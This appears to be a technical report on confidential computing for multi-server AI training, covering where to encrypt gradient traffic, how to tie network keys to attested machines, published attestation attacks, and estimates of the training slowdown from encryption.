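The GPU would need enough computing power to run the cipher. Petrie and Aarne estimate that AES-GCM takes about 75 operations per byte, and compare this with an H100's peak of 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second. At that rate, encrypting 900 GB/s of NVLink traffic would take about 3% of the chip's capacity. By the same method, a GPU that sends 50 GB/s and receives another 50 GB/s over the network would need about 0.4% (100 × 10⁹ × 75 / (1.98 × 10¹⁵)).

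This estimate is far too low for today's chips. The peak figure is for tensor cores, which multiply matrices, while AES consists of table lookups and bit operations. The H100's ordinary cores perform roughly 15 trillion integer instructions a second. Encrypting the network traffic would take half of that capacity if each instruction handled one byte, or an eighth if each handled four. Dedicated cipher circuits would do this work without using the ordinary cores.

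The GPU could do part of the work in advance. The pseudorandom stream in AES-GCM depends only on the key and nonce, so hardware can compute it before the data exists, as Petrie and Aarne note. Encryption then takes a single exclusive-or, although the tag still can't be computed until the ciphertext exists. Storing the stream for 448 MB of gradients would take another 448 MB of GPU memory.

Encrypting network traffic also requires a new way to manage nonces. In current confidential GPUs, according to Yang and Jog's *LÆGIS*, the CPU and GPU each keep a counter and advance it with every transfer. This avoids sending the nonce, but data must be decrypted in the order it was encrypted. NCCL sends chunks over several rings and NICs at once, so chunks from different connections can arrive in any order. Each connection would therefore need its own key and counter, or each message would have to carry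 its nonce. Yang and Jog propose storing nonces in the GPU's protected memory so that the CPU can encrypt pages early and out of order. In simulation, this made programs run 2.2 times as fast on average as they do under current confidential computing. Their design is for transfers between the CPU and GPU, but a GPU could store its counters for remote peers in the same way.

RDMA has no field for a tag computed by the GPU, so the tag has to travel as part of the data. For a 512 KiB chunk, a 16-byte tag and 12-byte nonce add only 0.005%, much less than a tag on every packet would add. But the receiver can't check anything until the whole chunk has arrived. If an attacker changes one packet, all 128 packets in the chunk are unusable, even though the NIC has already reported them as delivered. NCCL would need a way to request the chunk again or stop the run safely.

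To stop an attacker from replaying or swapping chunks, the authenticated data has to include the connection, step and chunk number. After a restart from a checkpoint, the step numbers repeat, so the GPUs need new keys.

Ordinary encryption by the GPU rules out SHARP, in which switches add up the gradients. *HEAR* (2023) avoids this problem by using homomorphic encryption, which lets a switch add encrypted numbers without reading them. In the simplest scheme of this kind, each GPU i adds a secret random number mᵢ to its value xᵢ. The switch computes the sum of all xᵢ + mᵢ, and the receivers subtract the sum of the mᵢ. On its own, this scheme doesn't stop a malicious switch from changing the result.

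### Prototypes of GPU encryption

*Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, University of Southern California, 2025) reports the most relevant experiment. The researchers implemented AES-GCM on the GPU's ordinary cores and used it to encrypt gradients passing between GPUs in one server. They split each message into numbered chains to compute authentication tags in parallel.

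With four GPUs, a training step took 8.7 times as long on average across six models, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2 XL. With eight GPUs, the average rose to 16 times.

Most of this slowdown came from the number of encrypted transfers. In a ring of n GPUs, each GPU sends 2(n − 1) times and receives 2(n − 1) times per all-reduce, which requires 4(n − 1) encryptions and decryptions. PyTorch splits GPT-2 XL's gradient into 142 all-reduces, so with four GPUs, each GPU performs 4 × 3 × 142 = 1,704 of these operations per step. Handling 430 MB at once took only 1.6 times as long as handling 44 MB, so Lee, Wang and colleagues combined the gradients into larger groups. Training GPT-2 XL then took about 3 times as long as without encryption on four GPUs, and 1.6 times as long on two.

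These figures are not a limit on what GPUs can do. GPT-2 XL trained on one example per GPU at a time, which left little computation to offset the time spent on encryption. The prototype also had no dedicated encryption hardware, whereas Blackwell GPUs now have hardware that encrypts their NVLink traffic. The experiment shows that software encryption on a GPU's ordinary cores is a poor substitute for a dedicated encryption circuit.

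Other accelerators have processors or circuits that could encrypt the traffic. *Ascend-CC* (2024) runs AES-GCM on the Arm cores inside Huawei's Ascend chips, using their built-in AES instructions. It encrypts models, inputs and results, which needs far less bandwidth than exchanging gradients. Microsoft's Maia 100 comes closest to a complete solution. According to the slides for *Inside Maia 100* (Xu and Ramakrishnan, 2024), the chip has twelve 400 Gb/s Ethernet ports and an encryption engine for its own RoCE-like protocol, so data can leave the chip already encrypted, without crossing PCIe to a NIC. The slides don't give a measured speed with encryption on, or describe attestation.

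NVIDIA's GPUs may already have much of the necessary hardware in their copy engines, which encrypt data sent to the CPU. If two GPUs in different servers could share a key, one GPU's copy engine could encrypt a chunk of data into shared CPU memory, the NICs could carry it unchanged, and the other GPU's copy engine could decrypt it. This would eliminate all four encryption passes on the CPUs. CPU memory would then be the bottleneck. Its bandwidth of about 820 GB/s, shared by eight GPUs, would allow each GPU roughly 25 GB/s in each direction. That is half the speed of a 400 Gb/s port, but 2.5 times the 10 GB/s that Asad and Grunseid measured. The copy engines might not reach 25 GB/s, and NVIDIA would have to change its firmware and drivers to support this scheme.

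### Where to keep the keys

| Keys held in | What the customer must trust besides the GPU | Plaintext on PCIe | Plausible speed per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential VM | CPU and the software in the VM | None | At most 10 GB/s on a B200 |
| NIC admitted to the VM | CPU, VM software, and the NIC's hardware, firmware and rules | None, if PCIe encryption covers the whole path | Up to 100 GB/s by NVIDIA's claims; no complete system |
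| Customer's DPU, as in IOValve | DPU, all the provider's hardware and its physical security | All data | Below 12.5 GB/s as tested; more without shaping |
| GPU | CPU and VM software that set up the job | None | About 25 GB/s through CPU memory; full port speed with new hardware |

Keeping the keys in the GPU exposes the least, because the GPU already holds the plaintext and so adds no new device to trust. The provider can also keep full control of the NICs. This design doesn't need a NIC, GPU and CPU from different makers to support TDISP together. But only the GPU's maker can build it, and NVIDIA hasn't announced it for traffic between racks.

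Until then, a customer who doesn't trust the people in the data center has to encrypt in the confidential VM and accept the low speed. A customer who does trust them can use a DPU that the customer controls. The code to check would then include the DPU programs, which are about 2,000 lines of C in IOValve, and the card's firmware and operating system.

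## How can a session key be tied to an attested machine?

Whoever issues a cluster's network keys has to know which machine receives them, wherever the cluster keeps them. Encryption doesn't establish this, because any two machines can run a Diffie–Hellman exchange and end up with a strong shared key, even if one of them belongs to an attacker. A certificate shows that the other machine holds a particular private key, but not what software it runs. Mihalcea (2026) points out in *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation with Secure Channel* that a compromised machine can still present a valid certificate.

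An attestation report covers the software, but a genuine report may describe a different machine from the one at the other end of the connection.

### A relay attack

Suppose a customer runs a key service that gives a job's network key to any server with an acceptable attestation report. The operator wants to get this key onto an unprotected rogue server. An honest confidential server is already running the customer's software.

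1. The rogue server opens a TLS connection to the key service and asks to join the job.
2. The key service sends a random challenge, so that nobody can reuse an old report.
3. The rogue server forwards the challenge to the honest server and requests a report.
4. The honest server's CPU signs a report containing the challenge and the measurements of its software.
5. The rogue server passes this report to the key service, which finds a valid signature, the right challenge and the expected software.
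6. The key service sends the network key over the TLS connection, which ends in the rogue server.

Every check gave the correct result, and the attacker didn't have to break into the honest server. *PRA-TLS* (2026) describes the same attack, carried out by a malicious application that gets its evidence from a second machine. Mihalcea cites a high-severity vulnerability, CVE-2026-33697, as an example of what attackers can do when the evidence isn't tied to the connection.

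*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who read each request and then pass it to the genuine service. The client still gets the right answer, so the victim may not notice the attack. In a training cluster, a rogue server could read gradients and forward them to a genuine one, and the run would continue as normal.

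### Putting the key inside the report

AMD and Intel CPUs let the software in a confidential VM add 64 bytes of its own choice to a report before the hardware signs it. This field can tie the report to a key:

1. The key service sends a random challenge.
2. The node generates a new key pair inside its protected memory. Its public key is X.
3. The node computes d = hash("node" ‖ challenge ‖ X) and has the CPU sign a report containing d.
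4. The key service checks the signature, the certificates and the measurements against the customer's policy. It also checks that the VM isn't in debug mode, which would let the host read its memory.
5. The key service recomputes d from its own challenge and the X it received, and compares the result with the value in the report.
6. If they match, it encrypts the network key so that only the holder of X's private key can decrypt it.

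If the rogue server now forwards the honest server's report and X, it receives a ciphertext it can't read. If it substitutes its own public key, the hash no longer matches.

A rogue server could still ask an honest server for a report containing a hash of the rogue server's key. This would work if the honest server's software put any value it was given into a report. The customer's policy should therefore accept only software that requests reports for keys it generated itself. The measurements identify the software, but someone has to read its code to confirm that it does this.

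The node also needs to authenticate the key service. Otherwise the operator could set up a fake service and give the nodes a network key that the operator already knows. The customer can prevent this by building the key service's public key into the VM image, where the measurement covers it.

A stolen private key can do more damage the longer the node uses it. In some designs, the attested key is also the long-lived key behind the server's TLS certificate. Gu, Chen and colleagues point out that a thief who copies that key can then impersonate the server and reuse its attestation from an ordinary machine. They recommend separate keys for the two purposes. If the attestation report covers a Diffie–Hellman value made for one connection, a thief who steals the matching private key can't use it for later connections.

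### Attested TLS

The IETF's SEAT (Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport) working group is looking for a standard way to combine attestation with TLS. The IETF draft *Pre-, Intra- and Post-handshake Attestation* (2026) sorts the candidates by whether attestation takes place before, during or after the handshake.

Sheffer, Mihalcea and colleagues (2026), in *Using Attestation in Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security*, propose doing it during the handshake. Client and server each begin with a hello message that includes a fresh random number and normally a Diffie–Hellman value. Both sides then compute

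```
base   = F("attestation base", hash(both hello messages))
binder = F(base, "attestation", hash(server's public key))
```

where F is a derivation function that TLS already uses. The server's hardware signs a report that includes the binder. The client computes the same value from the messages and certificate it received, and ends the connection if the two differ. Neither side can choose the binder alone, so a report from one connection is useless in another. For mutual attestation, the client produces a report with a binder based on its own public key.

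This design allows a server to keep its certificate's private key in a confidential VM and run the rest of TLS outside it. The report would still be valid, but the session keys and training data would be in unprotected memory. Sheffer and colleagues warn that the binding doesn't secure TLS software outside the protected environment. A customer's policy should require all TLS software to run inside that environment. They also say the design still needs formal validation. Their draft is a proposal, not a standard, and expires on 6 February 2027 unless they renew it.

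Usama and Tiru (2026) prefer attestation after the handshake, using an existing TLS feature that lets a server prove further facts about itself over an open connection. This leaves TLS unchanged, and the client could request new evidence later in a long training run. But the application has to wait to send secrets until the attestation succeeds.

Gu, Chen and colleagues built TLSLatch, which ties a TLS session to an attested server without changes to the application. A program in the server's confidential VM monitors the handshake and requests an attestation report covering the server's Diffie–Hellman value. A filter on the client blocks outgoing data until it has verified the report, then leaves the data path. TLSLatch completed 1 KB requests in 57–66% less time than a design that wraps TLS in a second, attested tunnel.

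The filter works because TLS data passes through the operating system. RDMA traffic bypasses the operating system, so the equivalent there would be to leave the queue pairs inactive until both ends have passed attestation.

### Attestation for IPsec and PSP

IKEv2 has no standard message for attestation reports. *Integrity Data Exchanges in IKEv2* (Wong, 2009) proposed one, but the draft expired, and the IETF doesn't appear to have a current replacement. The IETF has made more progress on EDHOC, a compact key exchange for small devices, with a working group draft that adds attestation to it, *Remote attestation over EDHOC* (Song and Selander, 2026).

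A customer can get much of the benefit without changing IKEv2. Each node generates its IKEv2 signing key in protected memory and sends the public key to the customer's certificate authority, along with an attestation report that covers the key. The authority checks the report and issues a certificate that expires after, say, a day. Two nodes then authenticate with these certificates as usual, and each valid certificate shows that its holder passed attestation within the last day. The IETF calls this the passport model because the node presents the result of an earlier check instead of going through a new one.

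With PSP, an attested TLS connection can serve as the secure channel that delivers each key to the sender.

### One server, several reports

Several devices in a training server produce their own attestation reports. The CPU signs one for the confidential VM, each GPU signs another, and each NIC or DPU may sign a third kind. A server with eight GPUs and eight NICs can produce 17 reports from three different manufacturers' devices.

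Checking the 17 signatures doesn't show that the devices work together. An operator could combine a genuine VM report from one server with genuine GPU reports from another, while the VM sent its data to something else.

The VM can close this gap because it communicates with the devices and its own software has been measured. It opens a session with each device and checks that the key behind the device's report also authenticated that session. It then extends the value in its own report:

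d = hash("node" ‖ challenge ‖ X ‖ hash(GPU reports) ‖ hash(NIC reports))

The key service receives all 17 reports, recomputes d and checks each report against the policy. The VM's measurement shows that trustworthy software compiled the list. If the VM admits the NIC through TDISP, the keys for the encrypted PCIe link come from the same session used to verify the NIC, so the report and the link belong to the same device.

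An attested session key shows that a VM is communicating with a genuine GPU, but not that the two are in the same server. A malicious hypervisor could in principle forward the VM's encrypted messages to a genuine GPU in another server. The data would remain secret because only that GPU could decrypt it. To keep data secret from software and network attackers, the customer needs an unbroken chain of encrypted links between verified devices. The machines' physical location matters when an attacker might open them.

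The network key also has to reach the card safely. In the simplest design, the key service sends it to the VM, whose driver writes it to the card over the encrypted PCIe link. The customer then relies on the VM's software not to leak the key and on the card's firmware not to reveal it to the provider.

Alternatively, the card can generate its own key pair and include the public key in its signed report. The key service then encrypts the network key with that public key, so the VM never has the network key in plaintext. A DPU that boots the customer's own image, as in IOValve, can do this in software, but an ordinary NIC would need support from its maker.

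### Admitting nodes to a job

Organisations already use attestation to control access to secrets. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes a system that delivers the key to an encrypted language model only after the server passes attestation. A key service for a training job could work in a similar way:

1. Before the run, the customer gives the service a list of accepted software and firmware measurements. The customer also lists the identities of the CPUs, GPUs and NICs that the provider has assigned to the job.
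2. Each server boots the customer's image, generates its keys and connects to the service over attested TLS.
3. The service checks the server's reports and confirms that none of its devices has already joined.
4. The service gives each NIC an identifier, the group key and the current epoch. If the cluster uses pairwise keys, it issues certificates instead.
5. Once every server has joined, the service lets the training software start.

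The list of device identities matters because attestation verifies a machine's hardware and software but doesn't show whose job the machine belongs to. Anyone who obtained the customer's image could start it on a genuine confidential server and pass every other check.

A central service also reduces the number of checks. A cluster of 24,576 GPUs has 3,072 eight-GPU servers, which produce 52,224 reports. If each report takes 10 milliseconds to check, one processor core can check them all in about nine minutes, and 32 cores can do it in 16 seconds. If each of the 823,000 active pairs in the earlier mixture-of-experts example attested directly instead, with both sides checking, the cluster would need about 1.6 million checks, each involving several reports.

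The customer can keep the service out of the operator's control by running it on their own premises or in a confidential VM that they have attested themselves.

A server admitted at the start of a run may not stay safe for the weeks that follow. Mihalcea recommends frequent attestation where a machine's state can change, but notes that a malicious change can still fall between two checks. The key service could require new reports before each change of the group key. If the key changed hourly, the service would have to check about 15 reports a second, which is easy. But the main measurement in an AMD report describes the VM as it started, so if an attacker later exploits a bug in the training software, a new report will contain the same measurement.

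### Deployed systems

Google and Apple both run inference services in which servers check one another before exchanging user data. These services show that mutual attestation can work across many servers, although neither is a training cluster.

Google's Private AI Compute processes requests from phones on confidential VMs and on Google's own AI chips, called TPUs. According to Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, a security review that Google commissioned from NCC Group, its servers connect as follows:

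1. Each server generates a key pair inside its protected environment when it starts.
2. It sends a report that includes the public key to Borg Prime, the central system that manages tasks on Google's network.
3. Borg Prime checks the report and signs a token for that public key. The token is valid for a limited time.
4. When two servers connect, each checks the other's token. They then use their key pairs to set up an encrypted session with ALTS, Google's counterpart to TLS.

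Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) adds that a server that fails attestation gets no credentials, so it can't connect to the other servers.

This is the passport model, with the operator issuing the credentials. The reviewers concluded that the design protects users well against a rogue administrator, but that Google as an organisation could still have Borg Prime issue fraudulent tokens. A company that rents a training cluster but doesn't want to trust the provider would have to replace Borg Prime with its own service.

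Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles requests that are too demanding for an iPhone. The user's device encrypts each request to the attested public keys of particular servers, which replace those keys periodically. Some requests need more than one server. According to a contents list of Apple's security guide, captured by ConductAtlas, a server can validate other servers' attestations "on behalf of a user's device". The device therefore has to check only the first server and can rely on it to validate the others.

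The list doesn't include how two nodes then agree on a key. Apple has published source code that may cover this, including a component called AppleComputeEnsembler, but 9to5Mac's *Security Bite* could only guess at its purpose.

Apple is extending Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud, on servers with Intel CPUs, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. This setup is closer to a rented training cluster because Apple doesn't own the hardware. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple keeps a permanent ledger of every Google machine in the service and holds the attested keys in a separate confidential VM that receives no outside input. For components that an attacker could use to extract user data, attestation depends on at least two independent manufacturers. Apple plans to introduce the full set of protections gradually.

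### When attackers extract the signing key

All of these systems assume that only genuine hardware can sign a report. Researchers have broken this assumption on several processors.

TEE.fail, a 2026 paper, used a probe on the connection between a server's CPU and its DDR5 memory. The memory was encrypted, but changes in the ciphertext revealed information about the data. According to *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026), this was enough to recover the key that certifies reports on an Intel TDX server. Battering RAM, another 2026 paper, used a cheap device on the memory connection to redirect the CPU's memory accesses after its start-up checks. On AMD processors, this could make a modified VM pass attestation as an unmodified one.

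*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* describes an attack that needs no probe. It uses software to extract the secret from which AMD's EPYC Milan processors, sold since 2021, derive their signing keys. AMD's design gives each firmware version its own signing key so that a report can prove the processor has the latest security fixes. Someone who has the secret can compute the keys for every version, so updating the firmware doesn't make that processor's reports trustworthy again.

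Intel and AMD responded to the two physical attacks by saying that these products are not designed to resist such attacks. According to *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, AMD has introduced some mitigations for attacks on memory, but they address only parts of the problem. The manufacturers' position is consistent with their documentation, but it leaves customers who rent a cluster exposed, because the operator's technicians have physical access to every server.

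An attacker with an extracted attestation key can sign a forged VM report containing the expected measurements, the current challenge and a hash of the attacker's own public key. The key service then encrypts the network key to the attacker, so the binding offers no protection. The attacker also needs acceptable GPU and NIC reports, but these can come from genuine devices, because the service relies on the forged VM report to show that the devices belong together.

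In a cluster with one group key, a single forged report could therefore expose as much as a compromised node, even if the attacker ran no GPU and took no part in the training. With pairwise keys, the attacker would have to take a working node's place and would receive only what that node's peers sent it. Encrypting the group key to the NIC instead of the VM would also help, because an attacker with only the CPU's signing key could see what that NIC received but would also have to break the NIC to get the group key.

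*TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes that a trusted organisation vouch that a given machine belongs to it and is in a place where physical attacks aren't feasible. This would stop an attacker from using a key extracted from a second-hand server to join someone else's cluster. It doesn't protect against the vouching organisation's own staff, so for a rented cluster it brings back much of the trust in the provider that confidential computing was supposed to remove.

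The customer's list of device identities is similarly limited. It blocks keys from processors outside the cluster, but not a key that a technician extracted from a listed server. The key service would detect two machines using the same identity at once. But servers in a large cluster regularly fail and rejoin, so the technician could shut down the real server and connect a rogue one in its place, as if the original had restarted.

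## How much does encryption between nodes slow training?

Servers are attested when they join a job and perhaps again at each key change, but they encrypt traffic in every training step for weeks. The slowdown depends mainly on where the encryption happens. By the estimates below, encrypting on a network card at line rate slows training by less than 1%, while sending gradients through the CPUs for encryption can make each step take several times as long. Nobody appears to have published measurements of either slowdown on a confidential cluster with more than one server.

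### A model of one training step

Confidential mode barely affects the calculations themselves. Yang, Sonji and Jog, in *Dissecting Performance Overheads of Confidential Computing on GPU-based Systems*, found that programs on an H100 ran almost as fast as usual once they had started, unless they fetched CPU memory on demand. The extra time comes mostly from moving data and issuing commands. A training step therefore takes about

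T = C + max(0, M − W),

where C is the time for computation and exchanges inside each server, M is the time for communication between servers, and W is the part of C during which the GPUs can also communicate. M is roughly

M = D / B + n × L,

where D is the data each GPU sends, B is the bandwidth, n is the number of messages that have to follow one another, and L is the delay of each. Encryption in the NIC lowers B slightly. The detour through the CPU lowers B a great deal and also raises L.

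Yang and colleagues use a similar model for a single GPU, in which a fixed fraction of the transfer time overlaps with other work. A fixed fraction would be misleading here, because computation can hide at most W seconds of communication, even if communication takes five times as long.

### A 70-billion-parameter example

Suppose a developer trains a model with 70 billion weights on 512 GPUs. The eight GPUs in each server share one copy of the model, so there are 64 copies. At two bytes per number, the gradient takes up 140 GB, or 17.5 GB per GPU. In a ring all-reduce across the copies, each GPU sends

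2 × 63/64 × 17.5 GB ≈ 35 GB.

The exchange takes 0.7 seconds at 400 Gb/s, or 50 GB/s. Encryption headers add about 1%, or 7 milliseconds. Asad and Grunseid measured 10 GB/s between a B200 and its CPU, and at that speed the exchange takes 3.5 seconds. On the H100 system that Yang and colleagues tested, the same path ran at about 3 GB/s, so the exchange would take nearly 12 seconds.

Training takes about six operations per weight and token. Assume that each copy processes 65,536 tokens per step and that each GPU performs 627 trillion operations a second, the speed Asad and Grunseid measured on a dense model with confidential mode off. Then

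C = 6 × 70 × 10⁹ × 65,536 / (8 × 627 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.5 seconds.

If no communication overlaps with computation, a training step without encryption takes 6.2 seconds. Encrypting in the NIC adds 0.1% to that time, and routing data through the CPU adds 45%.

In practice, GPUs start sending the gradients of the last layers during the backward pass, while they're still computing those of earlier layers. The backward pass takes about two-thirds of the computation time, or 3.7 seconds. In the ideal case, even the 3.5-second detour fits into that time and adds no delay. But developers often divide a batch into micro-batches to save memory, and the GPUs exchange gradients only after adding them up across all the micro-batches. The exchange can then overlap only with the last micro-batch's backward pass. With eight micro-batches, W is 0.46 seconds.

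The slowdown also depends on the number of GPUs. If the developer spreads the same total batch over 4,096 GPUs, each copy does an eighth of the work and C falls to 0.69 seconds, but each GPU still sends 35 GB.

| Case | Plaintext | Encrypted in the NIC | Through the CPU at 10 GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 GPUs, no overlap | 6.2 s | +0.1% | 9.0 s (+45%) |
| 512 GPUs, overlap with the whole backward pass | 5.5 s | No change | 5.5 s (no change) |
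| 512 GPUs, overlap with the last of eight micro-batches | 5.7 s | +0.1% | 8.5 s (+49%) |
| 4,096 GPUs, same total batch, one micro-batch per copy | 0.93 s | +0.8% | 3.7 s (4 times as long) |

The second row assumes that each direction gets the full 10 GB/s. A ring sends and receives at the same time, so if both directions had to share that rate, the exchange would take 7 seconds and the step 8.8 seconds. The NIC column assumes that the card encrypts at 400 Gb/s, which no independent test has confirmed for RDMA.

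Real training runs vary as widely as these cases. *Network Contention State Aware Dynamic Optimizer for Accelerator Collective Communication Libraries* (2026) cites earlier work in which communication took 23% to 64% of training time for several small language models, and up to 80% for LLaMA-2-7B. If a share f of the step is communication that doesn't overlap with computation, and encryption makes that communication take s times as long, the whole step takes 1 + f(s − 1) times as long. For shares of 23% to 64%, the step takes 0.2% to 0.6% longer if encryption in the NIC reduces throughput by 1%, and 1.9 to 3.6 times as long if encryption cuts throughput to a fifth. These are upper estimates, because the published shares may include traffic inside servers and communication that overlaps with computation.

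Developers of the largest models also haven't overlapped all communication with computation. According to *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025), a new communication library shortened the training steps of Meta's Llama 4 models by up to 12%.

### Sharding and expert parallelism

When developers shard a model so that each GPU stores only a slice of it, two operations replace the all-reduce. A reduce-scatter sums the gradients and leaves each GPU with one slice of the result. An all-gather collects slices of the weights from the other GPUs. Each operation moves half as much data as an all-reduce, according to a table in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). In the example, a run that does each once per step therefore still sends 35 GB per GPU.

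If the GPUs fetch the weights separately for the forward and backward passes, the total rises to 52 GB, which takes 1.0 second in plaintext at 50 GB/s and 5.2 seconds through the CPU at 10 GB/s. With eight micro-batches, the GPUs may fetch the weights 16 times and send 293 GB. That takes 5.9 seconds in plaintext, and nearly all of it can overlap with computation because the GPUs can fetch one layer while computing another. Through the CPU it takes 29 seconds, and the whole step takes five times as long as in plaintext.

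*NIXT* (2026) presents a trace of training the language model Nemotron-4 340B on 2,048 GPUs. Reduce-scatter and all-gather made up 99.7% of the data exchanged. About 70% of all bytes crossed only NICs, and 30% stayed on NVLink. In such a run, most of the communication would depend on network encryption performance.

Expert-parallel traffic is harder to overlap with computation, because an expert can't start work until its tokens arrive. Suppose a GPU processes 8,192 tokens per step and sends each to two experts on other servers, as a vector of 6,144 16-bit numbers. One exchange then carries 201 MB. The tokens travel to the experts and back in both the forward and the backward pass, so a 64-layer model needs 256 exchanges, which carry 52 GB in total. The transfers take 1.0 second at 50 GB/s and 5.2 seconds at 10 GB/s. Most of that time adds to the step unless the developer interleaves two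 batches. Keeping the experts within one server or rack avoids this delay, because their traffic then uses NVLink.

### When latency matters more than bandwidth

Sending a message of size m takes L + m/B seconds, where L is the delay and B is the bandwidth. The two terms are equal when m = L × B, which is 250 KB for a delay of 5 microseconds at 50 GB/s. For smaller messages, the delay makes up most of the sending time.

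In a large ring, messages can be small even when the gradient is large. If 512 GPUs exchange a 25 MB group of gradients, each segment is only 49 KB, and the exchange takes 1,022 hops in sequence. The hops add about 5 milliseconds of delay, compared with 1 millisecond to send the data. An extra microsecond of delay per hop would add another millisecond.

Bonato, Rastegari and colleagues (2026), in *Provisioning Networks for AI Supercomputers*, estimated how much network delay training jobs can tolerate without slowing much. They recorded the communication and computation in real runs, then calculated how long each training step would take at other network speeds and delays. Llama 70B on 128 GPUs hardly slowed until the delay reached about 100 microseconds. Grok-1, a mixture-of-experts model on 4,096 GPUs, became sensitive to delay at about 50 microseconds. Beyond that point, each step had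 to wait for about 22,500 messages sent one after another, so every additional 10 microseconds of delay added 0.2 seconds to a step of about 11 seconds.

Encryption in the NIC stays far below these thresholds. Even if the NIC holds each packet until it has checked the authentication tag, a full-size packet at 400 Gb/s waits about 0.08 microseconds.

The detour through the CPU can exceed them. At the speeds Asad and Grunseid measured, moving 4 KB between the GPU and the CPU takes 32 microseconds and moving 64 KB takes 35, so the time at these sizes is almost entirely a fixed delay. A message incurs this delay at both ends, for a total of more than 60 microseconds, not counting the time the VMs take to encrypt it for the network.

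Halving bandwidth from 200 to 100 Gb/s roughly doubled Llama's step time but left Grok-1's almost unchanged. The detour through the CPU, at 80 Gb/s or less, would therefore slow Llama mainly by reducing bandwidth and Grok-1 mainly by adding delay. Bonato and colleagues didn't model encryption, and their figures are lower bounds that leave out congestion and retransmission. At 4,096 GPUs, their estimate for the existing network was within 10% of the measured time.

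### Confidential training on eight B200 GPUs

The best measurements of confidential training come from a single server. Asad and Grunseid trained three model configurations on eight B200 GPUs with confidential mode on and off:

| Model | Step time, off | Step time, on | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41B dense, 16-bit | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
| 41B dense, 8-bit (FP8) | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |
| 43B mixture of experts | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |

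They estimate that training slows by 10% to 13% overall, and they recommend 16-bit precision. They attribute all of the slowdown to encrypted NVLink traffic between the GPUs. No gradients left the server, so these figures exclude network encryption, which would slow training further.

NVLink is a plausible cause of the slowdown, but lost bandwidth can't explain all of it. In a separate test on four GPUs, all-reduce speed fell from 185 to 156 GB/s, which the paper reports as a 10% loss but is actually 16%. At the lower speed, the same exchange takes 19% longer, so even a step spent entirely on communication would slow down by less than the 24% measured with FP8. For lost bandwidth alone to cause the 13% slowdown in 16-bit precision, communication would have to take up about 70% of the step.

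Higher latency probably accounts for some of the remaining slowdown. Encryption raised the time for a small write between GPUs from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds, and confidential mode added at least 12 microseconds to each command the CPU sent to a GPU.

Asad and Grunseid attribute the FP8 result to faster arithmetic, which shortens the step so that communication takes up a larger share of it. But the FP8 step was longer than the 16-bit one even with confidential mode off, so the 24% may reflect this software setup more than a general effect of FP8.

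### The study of data-parallel training

Lee, Wang and colleagues reported an average 8.7-fold slowdown on four GPUs, but that figure comes largely from how they ran the experiment. NVIDIA hadn't released drivers for confidential training on several GPUs in one VM, so the researchers imitated it with their own encryption software.

With this method, training times for the two image models were within 16% of those on a real confidential H100, and times for the language models differed by 1.3% on average. But this comparison used a single GPU, so it didn't cover gradient exchange between GPUs, the part of the system that caused the slowdown.

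The GPT-2 XL results show that the imitation behaves very differently from current hardware. Without encryption, the model's gradient exchanges took at most 2.6% of a step, so encryption would have had to slow them more than 1,500-fold to make the step 41.6 times as long. On the B200, NVLink encryption made an all-reduce 19% slower.

The comparison between training methods is more useful than the absolute figures. On two GPUs, the step time for GPT-2 XL rose by only 21% with sharding, but became about eight times as long with ordinary data parallelism under PyTorch's default settings. The sharded version needed five exchanges per step instead of 142. Replacing the ring with a tree, in which some GPUs must decrypt data from two others before passing on the sum, lengthened training by a further factor of 1.81.

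Combining gradients into fewer, larger exchanges should also reduce the slowdown from routing data through the CPU, because every transfer adds a fixed overhead. However, less of the communication would then overlap with computation. Combining gradients would help little if the NIC handled encryption, because it encrypts each packet separately regardless of the size of the exchange.

### No measurement across servers

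No public test appears to combine confidential GPUs, several servers and encrypted RDMA. In *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, Verma and Drean (2026) looked for earlier work and found only tests on single Hopper GPUs and one multi-GPU paper that used emulated drivers. The closest test is of IOValve, which slowed fine-tuning by 2.1% to 4.1% when Lee and colleagues measured it, but they used only two servers and GPUs with no confidential mode.

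No one has run the test yet, so a developer has to add up estimates. If the NIC could join the trust boundary and encrypt at line rate, a run on B200 servers in 16-bit precision might take 11% to 14% longer than an unprotected one, almost entirely because of encryption inside the servers. If the developer doesn't trust the provider's hardware, the only option on these servers today is the CPU detour, which could make the run take anywhere from about 11% to several hundred percent longer. A small model with large batches might be near the lower end.

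A convincing test would run the same job on the same servers without encryption, with encryption in the NIC, and with encryption in the CPU. It would also report the slowest steps, because averages from a few servers don't show how a large cluster behaves.

### One slow card delays every worker

In synchronous training, no GPU can start the next step until all copies of the model have exchanged their gradients. A ring runs at the speed of its slowest link. In the 512-GPU example with eight micro-batches, a single network card that encrypts at half speed lengthens its ring's exchange from 0.7 to 1.4 seconds. The step then takes 6.4 seconds instead of 5.7, or 12% longer, for all 512 GPUs. If the card falls to a tenth of its speed, as one user reported after a failed IPsec setup, the step takes 12 seconds.

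Short, random delays also add up. If each of 4,096 cards has a 0.1% chance of a delay in any step, the chance that at least one card is late is

1 − 0.999⁴⁰⁹⁶ ≈ 98%.

Almost every step would then run at the speed of a delayed card, even though each card is on time 99.9% of the time.

Bonato and colleagues estimated a milder effect for Grok-1, with the step slowing by 5% when 10% of messages took 250 microseconds instead of 5. But they calculated this as a weighted average of a run in which every message is fast and one in which every message is slow. That ignores the way one late message can hold up all the others, so it probably understates the slowdown.

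Slow workers are already common without encryption. Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis*, examined 3,079 training jobs at ByteDance, each on at least 128 GPUs. They estimated that slow workers made 42.5% of the jobs at least 10% slower. Computation was a more frequent cause than communication, mainly because some GPUs had more work than others. ByteDance had also built its network with spare capacity and tuned it carefully. Transfers affected by faults in switches and NICs tended to take a very long time.

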